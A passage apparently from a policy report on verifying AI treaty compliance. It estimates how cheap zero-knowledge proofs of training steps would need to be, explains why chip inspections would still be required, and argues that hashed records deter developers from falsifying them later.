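A rough calculation indicates how efficient the proofs would have to become. Suppose a training run has one million steps, the developer has committed to a record of each, and the verifier asks for proofs of 3,200 steps (0.32% of the run) chosen at random. If the states will accept 10% more computing, proving a step can take at most about 31 times as much computing as performing it. If it takes 10,000 times as much, the extra 10% is enough for only ten proofs, which have a 1% chance of exposing a developer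 who falsified 0.1% of the steps.

Even if proofs took little compute to produce, they would replace only part of an AI committee's work, because a valid proof covers only a declared run. The committee would no longer have to rely on the chip maker for evidence about that run, but inspectors would still have to count the chips, find hidden data centres and account for the time when declared chips were supposedly idle.

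Proofs could also deter cheating before they are practical to run. A developer who commits to hashes of its records today cannot change those records later. Cankaya notes that a forgery that gets past today's monitoring devices would also have to withstand future zero-knowledge proofs. If the agreement requires developers to keep their records for ten years, a cheater has to consider what verifiers will be able to check by then.
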